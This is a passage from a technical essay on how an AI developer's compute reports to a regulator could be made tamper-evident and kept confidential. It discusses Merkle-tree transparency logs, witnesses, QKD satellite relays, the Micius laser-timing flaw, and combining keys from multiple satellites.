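The simplest part is the sequence number, which reveals a gap in the middle of the series. But someone who holds only reports 1 to 14 can't tell from the numbers whether the developer wrote a fifteenth. The fixed schedule solves this, because report 15 is due on a known day. If two different signed reports are both numbered 15, the developer has to explain the conflict.

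Hashes can link the entries. The 64 bytes of a status message could hold an 8-byte number, an 8-byte time, 16 bytes about the state of the run and the 32-byte hash of the previous message. Changing the message for hour 40 would change the hash in hour 41, which would change the hash in hour 42, and so on. If the signed weekly report includes the latest hash, one signature covers all 168 status messages.

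With a chain like this, the record-keeper can still change hour 40 and recalculate the hashes from there on, and the new chain will be as consistent as the old one. Others can detect the change only if they have kept a later hash from the original chain, so the record-keeper has to send them hashes regularly.

Chains also become slow to check as they grow, because a reader has to work through every later message to confirm that one message belongs to a chain with a given final hash. At 169 messages a week, a year's record has 8,788 entries.

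### Borrowing from Certificate Transparency

Web browsers already rely on a better kind of record. A website proves its identity with a certificate, which a company called a certification authority issues and signs. An authority that makes a mistake or is hacked could issue a certificate for a bank's website to a criminal. Under the Certificate Transparency system, authorities submit their certificates to public logs, where the bank can look for any it never ordered. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, an experimental specification by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, notes that the same mechanism could log any kind of binary data.

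The logs arrange their hashes in a Merkle tree. With four reports it looks like this:

```
            root
          /      \
        AB        CD
       /  \      /  \
      A    B    C    D
```

A, B, C and D are the hashes of reports 1 to 4. AB is the hash of A and B together, CD is the hash of C and D, and the root is the hash of AB and CD. The log signs the root.

To confirm that report 3 is in the log, a reader needs only two other hashes, D and AB. The reader hashes report 3 to get C, hashes C with D to get CD, and hashes AB with CD. If the result equals the signed root, report 3 is in the log. For a year's 8,788 entries, such a proof takes at most 14 hashes, or 448 bytes. It also keeps the other reports secret, provided that each was hashed with a random value so that nobody can test guesses about its contents.

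The tree also lets a reader check that the log has only grown. When reports 5 to 8 arrive, the new root is the hash of the old root and a second hash covering the four new reports. Anyone who kept the old root can ask for the second hash, repeat the calculation and confirm that the first four reports are unchanged. Laurie and colleagues show that such a proof needs no more than about log₂ n + 1 hashes for a log with n entries, which is 15 for the year's record.

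### Receipts

When a log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed timestamp. Laurie and colleagues treat this as a promise to add the certificate to the tree within a fixed time, called the maximum merge delay. If the operator breaks the promise, anyone who holds the timestamp can prove it, and the operator can't deny having signed. The log may also return a root that is one delay old, so an entry can stay out of sight for up to twice the delay. The operator of a compute log with a one-hour delay could therefore hide a report for at most two hours without breaking the log's rules.

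For a weekly report, the developer would send the log a hash of the signed report and get a receipt. The developer would then send the report to its readers with proof that the hash is in the tree. By the time the regulator reads the figure, the developer has publicly committed to it, so the regulator can no longer replace it with its own.

The regulator should also sign a receipt stating the report's number, its hash and the time of arrival. But a regulator that wants to deny getting the report can refuse to sign, and the log's receipt doesn't prove delivery. The developer could address this by posting the encrypted report on several public servers. The pad makes the report unreadable without the key, and a regulator that could have downloaded it at any time would find it hard to claim that it never arrived.

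Receipts and signed roots could also carry hidden information, as a seismic station's signatures could. Laurie and colleagues worry that a log could track visitors by giving each one a slightly different signature. They recommend either deterministic signatures or a single signature for each entry and each root.

Certificate Transparency works partly because a bank knows which certificates it ordered and can recognise a false one. With compute reporting, nobody outside the developer knows the true total, so a false report can stay in the log for years without anyone objecting. The log would mainly help people who find other evidence later, such as an auditor or a former employee, by showing exactly what the developer claimed at the time.

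Browsers can also refuse certificates that come without proof of logging, which gives certification authorities a strong reason to log every certificate. Compute reporting would need someone to enforce logging in the same way. A cloud company might do this. The UN's scientific advisers describe a scheme in which the company would check a developer's declaration before giving it access to chips, and the company could ask for a log receipt at the same time. Developers that own their chips would not have to pass this check.

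### Witnesses

A dishonest log operator could show the regulator one tree and the foreign government another. Each tree would be internally consistent and have a signed root. Laurie and colleagues call these inconsistent views. Their specification has no solution for them, so they say users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. Readers could detect the inconsistency by comparing roots, unless someone controlled the readers' connections to each other.

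Newer logs use witnesses. According to transparency.dev's *can i get a witness network*, a witness is an independent party that checks that a log is append-only and works with other witnesses to make sure everyone sees the same history. When the log publishes a new root, the witness asks for proof that the new tree contains the old one and signs the root only if the proof is correct. Under *tlog cosignature*, a specification for these signatures, readers require a quorum of them before trusting any proof from the log. Readers don't have to contact one another, because the witnesses' signatures arrive with the root.

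The size of the quorum determines how many dishonest witnesses the system can tolerate. If there are five witnesses and each root needs four signatures, any two groups of four share at least three members, so the log could maintain two histories only if at least three witnesses signed both. If each root needed only three signatures, one dishonest witness could be enough. But with a quorum of four, the log would halt if two witnesses stopped signing. Governments that distrust each other would probably have to accept some risk of a stoppage.

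Witnesses see only hashes, so a rival government could act as a witness without learning anything about the runs. For the same reason, its signature does not show whether the figures are true.

The software for this exists. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda describes a set of compatible tools for building such logs, in which readers check the proof that an entry is in the tree instead of trusting the log's promise to add it. Public witness services are less mature. The website transparency.dev lists test witnesses and a production service still in preparation, so governments would probably have to run their own witnesses.

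### When nothing arrives

Sooner or later a report will fail to appear, so the parties need to agree in advance what that means. In the QKD protocol of Kiktenko and colleagues, if an authentication tag doesn't arrive within a set time, the receiving side discards the new key and stops. This is safe because the two sides lose only key material. The same rule would be bad for compute reports, since a developer with something to hide would want the reporting to stop.

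Under Certificate Transparency, a log that receives no new entries for a whole merge delay has to sign the same root again with a new timestamp. Readers can then distinguish a log with nothing to add from one that has stopped working. A developer's hourly status messages serve the same purpose, so they have to continue when no training is going on and explicitly state that there is nothing to report.

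Clouds don't interrupt these messages, because they use stored key and travel over ordinary networks. A missed satellite pass only means that the reserve doesn't grow. The regulator has its own copy of the shared key and knows how much is left, so the developer can't blame the weather for a missing report while they both have weeks of key remaining.

| What the regulator sees | Likely cause | Response agreed in advance |
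|---|---|---|
| No new key, but status messages arrive | Cloud, or a fault at a ground station | Nothing until the reserve falls to a set level |
| Status messages stop, then arrive together with none missing | Network failure | Note the gap and ask for an explanation |
| Status messages arrive, but the weekly report misses its deadline | The developer is late or is withholding it | Demand the report, then inspect |
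| Nothing arrives by any route | A major failure, someone blocking the messages, or a refusal to report | Telephone, then send someone |

A late message shouldn't trigger a response too quickly. The test-ban treaty's communications network was available 96.6% of the time in 2025. At that rate, about six of the 168 hourly messages would be late in an ordinary week, and if each one set off an alarm, officials would soon learn to ignore alarms. Messages that arrive in a batch after a failure deserve some suspicion, because even if their numbers and hashes are consistent, the developer could have written all of them at the end.

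A blocked report is harder to tell from a withheld one. If the developer sent the report over several networks and the log holds its hash, the developer has evidence that it tried to report. If the log has no hash and the developer could reach other parts of the internet, the developer probably didn't try. This test proves little unless the log can be reached by routes that neither the developer nor the regulator controls.

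A developer might also let its reserve run down on purpose, by missing passes and blaming cloud or equipment. An inspector can check the weather records and the telescope, but it would be simpler to agree that a low reserve has consequences whatever the cause. For example, when the reserve falls to ten days, the developer might have to switch to AES and let the regulator's engineers visit the station.

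If the satellite key runs out, the developer can still send the log a hash of the signed report by the deadline, because doing so uses none of the key. The regulator would have to wait for the figure until the next clear night, or until someone delivered the report by hand, but the developer could no longer change it.

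## What the relay must be trusted with

The pads and tags depend on the satellite, which supplies the keys for both, but a hash in the log does not. Liao and colleagues write that a relayed key is "known only to the two communicating parties and the satellite". They assume in their security analysis that nobody misuses the satellite's copy, but governments that distrust each other cannot assume this.

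### What a dishonest operator could do

The operator is whoever controls the satellite's software. A dishonest one could interfere with the developer's reports in several ways.

| What the operator could do | Would the developer notice? | Would the regulator notice? | Would a signature stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read reports | No | No | No |
| Forge reports whose tags use the satellite's keys | Only on seeing the regulator's copy | No | Yes |
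| Give the two ends different keys | Only if the regulator complained | Yes if the report became gibberish, perhaps not if one figure changed | It would expose the change |
| Refuse to supply keys | Yes | Yes | No |
| Keep old keys and leak them later | No | No | It would stop later forgery but not later reading |

To read a report, the operator needs the encrypted message as well as the key. The developer might post its encrypted reports on public servers so that it can prove it sent them if the regulator denies receiving them. This would make spying easier, because the operator could download the encrypted reports.

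The operator also knows the secret numbers behind every tag, so it can forge reports just as the regulator can. To pass one off as the developer's, it would only have to intercept the original on its way to the regulator. A signature lets the regulator detect the forgery, if the regulator got the developer's public key from somewhere other than the satellite. The hourly status messages are more vulnerable, because the developer signs their chain of hashes only once a week. A forger could send up to 168 false messages before the weekly signature revealed them.

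The operator can change a figure more subtly by giving the two ends different keys. In the earlier four-bit example, the developer encrypts eleven with the pad 0110. If the operator has given the regulator the pad 1110, the regulator reads three. The tag is still valid because it covers the encrypted message, which nobody altered in transit. The operator needs to know where the figure will be in the file, but not what the report will contain. The signature check would fail, though, because the developer signed eleven.

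The two stations could also catch this trick by exchanging signed fingerprints of their keys before using the keys. The published procedure for Jinan-1 doesn't include this step. The checksum that Li and colleagues describe compares the satellite's key with one station's key, so it doesn't check what the other station received.

A refusal to supply keys would be obvious on a clear night with a working telescope, but the reason might not be. The operator could blame a fault, and it could report more faults over some countries than others. A 30-day reserve of keys would give the developer and the regulator time to argue about the cause.

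Anyone who stored the encrypted reports could read them as soon as they obtained the keys, even years later, and neither the developer nor the regulator would have seen anything unusual when the reports were stored.

Signatures prevent the operator from changing a figure undetected, but it can still read reports and cut off the supply of keys. They should therefore reassure the foreign government, which mainly fears a false copy, more than the developer, which mainly fears losing its secrets.

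### Assumptions about the equipment

Even an honest operator has to rely on equipment and people that it can't fully check.

The satellite's design must contain no hidden function that copies keys or sends them to the ground. Security proofs for QKD offer little help with this. Zuo, Ghalaii and Pirandola (2025), in *Realistic Threat Models for Fiber and Free-Space Continuous-Variable Quantum Key Distribution*, define five levels of trust in the equipment for a different kind of QKD, which measures light as a wave. At the lowest level of trust, the eavesdropper controls the losses and noise inside both devices. Even that level assumes an honest sender, so it doesn't cover a satellite built to spy.

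Users of the relay must trust that its manufacturers built it as designed. Li and colleagues list nine affiliations for the Jinan-1 work, two of them companies. Each organisation that handled the hardware or software could have altered it.

The random numbers must be unpredictable. On Micius, a device that measured thermal noise produced four random bits for every pulse, or 400 million a second. If a manufacturer replaced this device with a program that expanded a secret 256-bit number, the output could still pass every statistical test. Someone who knew the secret number could regenerate all the bits, intercept the radio messages between the satellite and the station, and work out the final key without contacting the satellite.

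The satellite's operator must erase keys after they are used. Liao and colleagues planned for Micius to store Xinglong's key for two hours, until the satellite reached Nanshan. Jinan-1 also keeps the original random numbers until it has finished processing them. The operator must erase these too, since they are enough to rebuild the key, and no one on the ground can confirm the erasure.

The command link must also be secure. Micius performed the relay step when its ground command requested it. An intruder who could send commands might be able to order the satellite to relay the developer's key to their own station without breaking any encryption.

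The same key also exists on the ground. An intruder could have read it at seven places between the end users, counting the satellite and the six relays between Xinglong and Beijing. If an intruder had a 1% chance each year of getting into each place, the chance of getting into at least one in a year would be nearly 7%. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) say in *Towards Global Quantum Key Distribution* that relays between cities usually stand in suburban areas, where watching for intruders takes a lot of people and money. China's Beijing–Shanghai quantum line relied on 109 nodes.

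### What being in orbit protects

A satellite is much harder to break into than a relay in a suburban building, because nobody can walk up to it and it has no on-site staff to bribe. A spacecraft could approach it, but few countries could manage that, and others might see it happening.

Orbit doesn't keep out radio signals, however, so commands can still reach the satellite and its owner can still send new software. Orbit also doesn't protect against a flaw or hidden function that was there at launch. The participating governments can't open the satellite to inspect it, whereas inspectors could dig up a seismometer sealed in concrete. Engineers can't change the satellite's hardware after launch either, as Ivchenko, Khmelev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security of Quantum Key Distribution with Passive Basis Choice*.

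Physical isolation is therefore most valuable to people who already trust the satellite on launch day.

### The lasers on Micius

An independent check of Micius suggests that such trust can be misplaced without anyone acting dishonestly. In *Micius, the world's first quantum communication satellite, was hackable*, Alexander Miller (2025) measured when the satellite's lasers fired and found them badly out of sync. Miller, a physicist at the National University of Singapore, previously worked in Russia, according to Bela's *China’s quantum satellite can be hacked, Singapore-based scientist warns*. The data came from QSpace Technologies, a Russian company, and covered three sessions linking Micius with a station at Zvenigorod, near Moscow, between October 2021 and March 2022.

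Four of Micius's eight lasers produced the bright pulses, called signals, in the four polarisations, and the other four produced the dim decoys. According to *Satellite-Based Quantum Communication* (2026), the decoy method works only if signals and decoys are indistinguishable in everything except their average number of photons. In 2017 Liao and colleagues reported that the lasers were synchronised to within 10 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). Each pulse lasted about 200 picoseconds, so a 10-picosecond difference would have been hard for an eavesdropper to exploit.

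To test this, Miller compared the arrival times of pulses from different lasers at the same detector. A vertical signal and a vertical decoy follow the same path to that detector, so any consistent difference between them must come from the satellite. In the October session, a single arrival time was uncertain by about 720 ps, far more than the delays Miller was looking for, but averaging many detections reduces the uncertainty enough to measure them. The average of 10,000 detections, for example, is uncertain by about 7 ps.

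The table, calculated from Miller's list of delays, shows how many picoseconds after each signal laser the matching decoy laser fired.

| Polarisation | 31 October 2021 | 9 March 2022 | 23 March 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical | 312 | 308 | 297 |
| Horizontal | 246 | 224 | 220 |
| +45° | 194 | 164 | 163 |
| −45° | 37 | 16 | 22 |

For the vertical pair, the delay was longer than the pulse. Miller calculated how well an eavesdropper could exploit this delay if her detectors had no timing error. She sets two time windows, each 235 ps wide, one around the signals and one around the decoys, and ignores any photon that arrives outside them. She keeps 83.5% of the photons, the same share as the station kept, and identifies the type of pulse correctly in 98.7% of cases. Miller regards this as a minimum, because an eavesdropper with more efficient detectors could use narrower windows.

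This would defeat the decoy test, because an eavesdropper who can recognise the decoys can let through just enough of them to keep the ratio of signals to decoys at its usual eight to one. Using other researchers' model of such an attack, Miller calculated that a delay of 300 ps reduces the secret key rate to zero. The operators could then no longer guarantee that any of the key was secret, although an eavesdropper would not necessarily know all of it.

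### How serious the flaw was

Miller calculated a weakness but did not carry out an attack. An attacker would have had to intercept the pulses on their way down, count the photons without disturbing their polarisation, and store some of them until the station announced its settings. She would also have needed far better timing than the Russian station had. With an uncertainty of 720 ps, she would have identified even the vertical pulses correctly less than 60% of the time.

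The 98.7% figure also applies only to the vertical pair in the October session. An eavesdropper with perfect detectors could use a simpler rule and call a pulse a decoy if it arrives after the midpoint between the two lasers. On Miller's assumptions about the shape of the pulses, she would be correct for about 97% of vertical pulses, 93% of horizontal, 87% of +45° and 59% of −45°. Since the zero-key result depends on a delay of 300 ps, a calculation that treated each polarisation separately might leave some secret key.

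The arrival time of a pulse could also reveal something about the key bit itself, because the −45° signal laser fired between 110 and 163 ps after the +45° one, and those two polarisations stand for 0 and 1. Miller notes that the attack model ignores differences among the polarisations, and the study did not examine differences in colour or direction.

It is unclear when the delays between the lasers began. Miller thinks they may already have been present in the 2017 experiments, because they barely changed over several months and a later fault would have had to affect several independently controlled lasers. This is plausible, but three sessions that began five years after launch are not enough to settle it. The team knew in 2017 that such leaks were possible, because it explicitly left them out when it calculated the secret key.

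The Micius team does not appear to have published a reply. The Quantum Insider's *Study Finds Security Flaw in World’s First Quantum Satellite* (2025) reports that Miller presented the work at a conference in Japan but includes no response from the team. Nobody can repeat the measurement on the satellite now, so any further checks will have to use recordings from earlier passes. According to PostQuantum's *Micius, the World’s First Quantum Communication Satellite, Has Left the Sky* (2026), tracking data showed by late January 2026 that Micius had re-entered the atmosphere, although the site found no official statement.

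For a compute channel, this kind of flaw adds rival states and the satellite's builders to the possible threats. The operator already has the keys, but a rival state with no access to the satellite might be able to learn about them by studying the lasers. A builder who wanted to help that state could introduce a small delay and later call it a mistake. Nothing suggests that this happened with Micius, but the measurements alone could not show whether the flaw came from sabotage or carelessness.

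### Later designs

Jinan-1's single laser should remove the mismatch, although the satellite wasn't a response to Miller's paper, which came out almost three years after the launch. Optical modulators set each pulse's brightness and polarisation after it leaves the laser, and all the pulses go out through the same fibre. Li and colleagues say that this ensures uniform timing, colour and direction. The design gives good reason to believe them, but the ground-test results they report are for brightness and polarisation, not for those three properties.

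Miller recommends considering a single laser but warns that it doesn't guarantee safety. Varying the laser's drive current can change a pulse's timing as well as its brightness, and modulators can leak information too. Satellites that send entangled photons would avoid the attack on decoys, though they might leak information in other ways.

In *Modular source for near-infrared quantum communication*, Berra, Agnesi and colleagues (2023) propose a light source for a second generation of QKD satellites. They describe it as immune to side channels, which are leaks through physical details that the protocol ignores. That is a strong claim for a device that only its designers have tested. The source's modular construction may matter more to distrustful governments, because Berra and colleagues say it makes the source simpler to test and qualify for space.

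### What a ground station can check

The Zvenigorod station comes closest so far to a foreign participant auditing someone else's relay. On 1 March 2022 it made a key with Micius, which then linked the station to Nanshan, 3,800 km away. *Eurasian-Scale Experimental Satellite-based Quantum Key Distribution with Detector Efficiency Mismatch Analysis* (Khmelev, Duplinsky and colleagues, 2023) reports an initial secret key of 629,000 bits, which shrank to 310,400 bits after the team allowed for differences in sensitivity among the station's own detectors.

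Unequal detectors make the key less random. For one pair of polarisations, Ivchenko and colleagues estimate that the detector for one bit value registered 14.6% of photons and the detector for the other registered 8.6%. About 63% of the bits from that pair would therefore have the same value, making them easier for an eavesdropper to guess. Their more rigorous calculation for the same session reduced the key again, to 271,670 bits. It still assumes that the eavesdropper can't manipulate the detectors or add photons to the pulses.

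The station's scientists could make these corrections because they owned the detectors. They relied on published figures for the satellite's brightness levels, and their use of the decoy method assumed that signals and decoys looked alike. Miller's data from eight days later suggest that the signals and decoys differed. If the zero-key result applied to this session, the correct key length would be zero.

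A station can't check brightness well, for example. If the operator doubled the brightness of every pulse, signals would still be about eight times as bright as decoys, and the station would record more photons. That could look like a clear night, since Liao and colleagues estimate that the atmosphere alone reduces the light by a factor of two to six. But the share of signals with two or more photons would rise from 19% to 47%, and an eavesdropper could exploit all of these multi-photon signals.

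A station cannot observe how the satellite chooses its random numbers, whether it erases old keys, or which other stations it has given them to. Even if every optical reading were perfect, the operator could still have kept every key.

Even so, the checks a station can do are worth having. Miller's method uses only what the satellite announces anyway, so a station could measure the delays after each pass without giving up any key. An agreement on compute reporting could require every station to do this and publish the results. The delays on Micius became public three years after the last of the sessions, and only because a company shared its data.

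### Inspection before launch

Inspectors who had the satellite on a bench could examine much that a ground station can't. They could measure the brightness of each pulse before the light spreads out. They could look inside the random number generator, compare the installed software with code that every government has read, and test whether deleted keys are really gone. They could easily find a delay of 300 ps, because with plenty of light the averaging would take a fraction of a second.

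The inspectors should not work for the builder. The 10 ps figure came from the builder, and the first outsider to publish a check of it found delays up to 30 times as long. Zhang and colleagues worry less about attacks on transmitters than about attacks on receivers, because transmitters are easier to monitor. The Micius case shows that easier monitoring helps little unless someone independent does it.

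Certification would turn such an inspection into a standard set of tests that a laboratory applies to every device. The tests could start with the known attacks that Zhang and colleagues list. In a laser-seeding attack, for example, someone shines light into the transmitter to interfere with its laser, which a component that lets light through in only one direction can block. In a blinding attack, bright light overwhelms the receiver's detectors, which a separate watchdog detector can detect. Since either end can be attacked, both would need certificates, including the developer's rooftop station. Zhang and colleagues caution that monitoring devices can have weaknesses of their own. Tests based on known attacks also can't cover those that nobody has thought of yet.

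Inspectors would also need to know that the satellite they tested is the one that is launched. Governments could have spare copies of the payload built and take some apart, as with the seismic packages. This is more realistic for a payload as small as Jinan-1's than for one the size of Micius's. If inspectors dismantled two of three identical payloads, a single rigged one would have a one-in-three chance of reaching orbit. They would then have to seal the third and guard it until launch.

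A certificate describes the satellite on the day of the test, but the launch shakes it, its parts age, and the operator can send it new instructions. Miller recommends that future satellites accept commands from the ground to correct their laser timing, which Micius apparently could not do. This would be a sensible way to make repairs, but the same command could also create a delay after the inspectors leave. If governments allow such commands, they should require the operator to announce each one in advance, and the stations should measure the lasers again on the next clear pass.

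## Reducing the trust placed in any one relay

A satellite holds a copy of every key it relays, even if inspectors have checked it carefully. Governments could make that copy useless on its own by combining keys from several satellites, or they could use a method in which the satellite never learns the key. Combining keys requires only equipment that has already flown, while the second method is further off. *Quantum Information Processing, Sensing and Communications* (2024) includes a roadmap that allows up to ten years for networks of trusted relays and five to more than ten for partially trusted ones, though it describes these timelines as speculative.

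### Combining keys from rival satellites

De Santis, Kravtsov and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel trusted node approach for satellite quantum key distribution*, propose making a separate key through each of several satellites and XORing the results. Suppose three countries each run a satellite, and each satellite carries out the ordinary relay procedure. The developer and the regulator then share three keys, which they combine:

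| Source | Bits |
|---|---|
| Key from satellite 1 | 0110 |
| Key from satellite 2 | 1011 |
| Key from satellite 3 | 1100 |
| Final key: XOR of all three | 0001 |

If the operators of satellites 1 and 2 pooled their keys, they could calculate 0110 XOR 1011 = 1101. They would still know nothing about the final key, because each of the sixteen possible keys from satellite 3 would give a different final key. The missing key acts as a one-time pad on the other two, so one honest relay is enough to keep the final key secret.

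Using several satellites reduces the trust placed in each one only if they operate in parallel. Each relay then has only a piece of the key, whereas every relay in a chain handles the whole key, so each extra one is another place to steal it. De Santis and colleagues describe every additional operator in a parallel system as a "hedge" against the others. The method also protects against honest mistakes. If a flaw like the one in Micius's lasers exposed one satellite's key, a satellite with a different design could keep the final key secret.

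The stations can collect the keys in any order and on different nights. The final key is only as long as the shortest of the three, so each satellite has to supply the developer's full weekly need of about 190,000 bits. At the lowest yield listed for Jinan-1, one pass per satellite would be enough.

A ground station would have to work with satellites designed by different teams. De Santis and colleagues say most of today's systems send their quantum signals at wavelengths between 750 and 850 nanometres, which one receiver can collect. The tracking lasers range from about 500 to 1,610 nanometres, with almost no agreement on a wavelength, so a station would need two kinds of tracking sensor.

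The bigger problem is a shortage of satellites. In 2024 De Santis and colleagues listed nine missions from Canada, Singapore and several European countries that they expected would launch by 2026. None belonged to the United States or China. Eagle-1, one of the nine, still hasn't launched.

### Letting one relay fail

With XOR, the developer and the regulator get no key if any one satellite is missing. Threshold secret sharing avoids this by splitting a key into pieces, called shares, so that a chosen number of shares is enough to recover the key and any smaller number reveals nothing about it.

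The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979, based on the fact that two points determine a line. Suppose the developer's key is the number 42 and arithmetic is mod 101. The developer picks a random slope, 17, and calculates 42 + 17x for x = 1, 2 and 3, which gives the shares 59, 76 and 93. The developer encrypts each share with the key from a different satellite and sends all three to the regulator.

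If only the first two can be decrypted, the regulator subtracts 59 from 76 to get the slope, 17, then subtracts 17 from 59 to get 42. Someone who has only the 59 learns nothing about the key, since every possible key fits some slope. *Securing a Quantum Key Distribution Network Using Secret Sharing* (2012) applied secret sharing to QKD relays and noted that it requires at least one extra relay.

To compare the two methods, suppose that each relay has a 0.1 chance of being corrupt and a 0.8 chance of being available, independently of the others. XOR of all three is exposed only if all three are corrupt:

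0.1³ = 0.001

A two-of-three threshold is exposed if at least two are corrupt:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The same reasoning gives the chance that enough relays are available.

| Arrangement | Chance of exposure | Chance of working |
|---|---|---|
| One relay | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| XOR of three relays | 0.001 | 0.512 |
| Any two of three relays | 0.028 | 0.896 |

The threshold scheme beats a single relay on both counts against an outsider who starts with no keys. But a government that runs one of the satellites already has that satellite's key. Its chance of reading a key made with XOR is 0.01, because it has to corrupt both of the other satellites. With the threshold scheme the chance is 0.19, because corrupting either one is enough. That is worse than relying on a single satellite run by someone else. This is a strong reason to prefer XOR when the relays belong to the governments that distrust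 each other.

The 51% figure for XOR's availability also overstates the problem. Cloud over a ground station blocks all three satellites on the same night, so if cloud causes most of the outages, both methods work about 80% of the time. A station with 30 days of stored key can also keep operating through a few nights without new key. Long outages are a bigger problem, and may occur if a satellite fails or its operator withdraws it. The governments could agree to drop any satellite that transmits nothing for a month and XOR the remaining two keys, at an exposure of 0.01, but anyone who controlled two of the satellites would then have a reason to disable the third.

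### When the relays are not independent

The exposure figures assume that the relays fail independently. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that all three satellites contain a part from the same supplier with the same hidden flaw, such as a predictable random number generator. XOR's exposure then rises from 0.001 to 0.011, and the threshold scheme's from 0.028 to 0.038, so XOR's advantage falls from a factor of 28 to about 3.5. Using satellites from three different countries therefore provides little assurance unless someone also compares their parts lists.

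De Santis and colleagues expect different manufacturers to produce somewhat different hardware and software, even for the same protocol. These differences should help protect the satellites, but the ground station still receives every key through the same telescope, and perhaps the same detectors, and combines the keys on one computer. An attacker who controlled the station would therefore not need to corrupt any satellite.

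Haider and Khalique (2026), in *Multi-path Security in Quantum Networks with Trusted Nodes*, study the same problem for networks in general. They assume that each relay is secure with probability P, independently of the rest, and that nobody knows which relays are compromised. A path with L relays is then secure with probability P^L. If the users XOR the keys from several paths that have no relay in common, the final key is secure with probability

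1 − (1 − P^L₁) × (1 − P^L₂) × …

with one bracket for each path.

They apply the method to networks of ten nodes in seven shapes. Lines, stars and simple trees gain nothing from it, because they offer only one path between any two users. A wheel, in which a ring of nodes also connects to a central hub, does much better. Their search procedure can find a set of paths that stays secure if up to T relays are compromised, but the time it takes grows exponentially with T.

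Haider and Khalique conclude that communication is completely secure when both users have more links than there are compromised relays. However, extra links don't help if their paths meet at a single relay further on. The 2017 experiment had this weakness because of its six ground relays. Assuming the same 1% yearly risk at each relay as before, using three satellites instead of one and XORing their keys would reduce the total exposure only from 6.8% to 5.9%. Putting a telescope on the user's own roof would reduce it far more.

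The reported key rates are the rate of the slowest path multiplied by the probability that the network is secure, so they appear to rise with each added path. An extra path makes the key more likely to be secret, but it can't produce more key because the slowest path still limits the amount.

### Altered keys

Haider and Khalique assume that a corrupt relay may leak a key but doesn't change it. A dishonest satellite operator could also change the key, for example by giving the two ends different keys.

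Although combining keys with XOR reduces the number of people who can read a report, it makes damaging one easier. If satellite 3 gives the regulator 0100 instead of 1100, the regulator's final key becomes 1001 instead of 0001, and the first bit of the decrypted report flips. Any of the three operators could do this alone. Under the earlier assumptions, there is a 27% chance that at least one of them is corrupt, compared with 10% for a single relay.

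Secret sharing has the same weakness. Suppose someone changes the second share from 76 to 79:

| Shares used | Key recovered |
|---|---|
| First and second | 39 |
| First and third | 42 |
| Second and third | 51 |

A regulator with all three shares can tell that something is wrong, but not which share was altered. With only the first two, it would accept 39 with no sign of an error. A fourth relay would let it identify the altered share, which would be the only one off the line through the other three.

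Signed fingerprints can expose mismatched keys from a single satellite, and they are a cheaper solution here too. The stations could compare a fingerprint of each satellite's key before combining the keys, and a mismatch would identify the satellite responsible. The fingerprints reveal a little about the keys, so the stations would have to shorten the keys to compensate.

### Entangled photons

*A Survey on Quantum-Safe Cryptographic Mechanisms* (2026) points out that using multiple relays makes eavesdropping harder but not impossible. A relay that never has the key, however, cannot leak it. Liao and colleagues suggested eventually using entanglement to avoid the need to trust the satellite.

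In entanglement-based QKD, the satellite produces pairs of entangled photons and sends one photon from each pair to each station. Entanglement means that if both stations use the same setting, upright or diagonal, they get matching readings that nobody could have predicted. The stations keep those readings and discard the rest. The satellite has no copy of the key because the key doesn't exist until the stations measure the photons.

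A dishonest operator could have the satellite send ordinary photons with chosen polarisations. If it sent a horizontal photon to each station, both would read 0 in the upright setting, and the operator would know the bit. But in the diagonal setting each station would get a random reading, so the two would disagree half the time. About a quarter of the sifted bits would therefore be wrong, as when an eavesdropper intercepts every pulse in BB84. The stations can catch a dishonest operator in the same way as any other eavesdropper.

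However, a pair is useful only if both photons arrive. If one photon in 1,000 reaches each station, only one pair in a million is useful. Both stations must also have a line of sight to the satellite at the same time, which limits how far apart they can be (*A Guide to Global Quantum Key Distribution Networks*, 2020).

Yin, Li and colleagues (2020) tried this with Micius and two Chinese stations, Delingha and Nanshan, 1,120 km apart. According to Lu and colleagues, the satellite sent 5.9 million pairs per second, and the stations together detected about two pairs per second. In 3,100 seconds they collected 3,100 sifted bits, of which 140 were wrong. The team reported a final rate of 0.12 bits per second, or about 370 bits in all.

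That turned out to be too optimistic. Lim, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Security analysis of quantum key distribution with small block length*, found that the original analysis had not properly allowed for the error rate being estimated from a small sample. Three of the four authors had worked on the experiment. Their improved method yielded about six secret bits from the same data, with at most a one-in-a-million chance of a security failure. At the one-in-ten-billion level the team had originally claimed, it yielded no secret key.

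Six bits of key could encrypt the four-bit compute total from the earlier example, but would be too few for a 128-bit tag. Even at 0.12 bits per second, a five-minute pass would yield only 36 bits, so the developer would need more than 14 years of clear nights to collect enough key for one week's messages.

Lu and colleagues say that a newer source, producing a billion pairs per second, would raise the rate about a hundredfold. Sidhu, McCarthy and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Operational performance of finite-key entanglement-based satellite quantum key distribution* that a satellite with Micius's pair rate and telescope sizes could produce 32,700 bits in one ideal pass directly over both stations. Six such passes would cover the developer's week. Micius itself produced only hundreds of bits over several passes, which Sidhu and colleagues attribute partly to its less favourable route.

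Distance is harder to overcome. With their standard equipment and a satellite at 500 km, Sidhu and colleagues get a key only if the stations are no more than about 1,100 km apart. A higher satellite is visible from stations farther apart, but the extra losses outweigh this, and raising the satellite to 700 km cuts the maximum separation to about 500 km. Such a satellite couldn't connect San Francisco with Washington or Beijing.

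Jian-Wei Pan, who led the Micius experiments, told Xinhua (2020) that the method keeps communication secure even if the satellite is compromised. The key does stay secret if the detectors on the ground are sound, but an attacker who could influence which detector responded might be able to steer the readings. Yin's team filtered the incoming light by colour, direction and arrival time, and watched for bright light that could blind the detectors. Each government could inspect such equipment at its own station. A compromised satellite could still stop sending photons, and the stations would have to authenticate their ordinary messages to each other.

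### A satellite that only compares

The light can also travel upwards. Each station sends faint pulses to the satellite, which measures the two signals together and announces how they compare. Roughly speaking, if the developer's bit is 1 and the regulator's is 0, the satellite announces that they differ, and the regulator flips its bit. The operator knows that the bits were different but not which station had the 1. If the operator lies about the result, the keys won't match, and the stations will discover this when they compare a sample of their bits.

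The stations have to trust their own lasers but nothing on the satellite. This is attractive after the problems with Micius, because a government can test a laser on the ground whenever it likes. *Optimised finite key for satellite up-link entangled quantum key distribution* (2026) mentions this arrangement as an option for users who don't trust the satellite, although its calculations are for a different kind of uplink.

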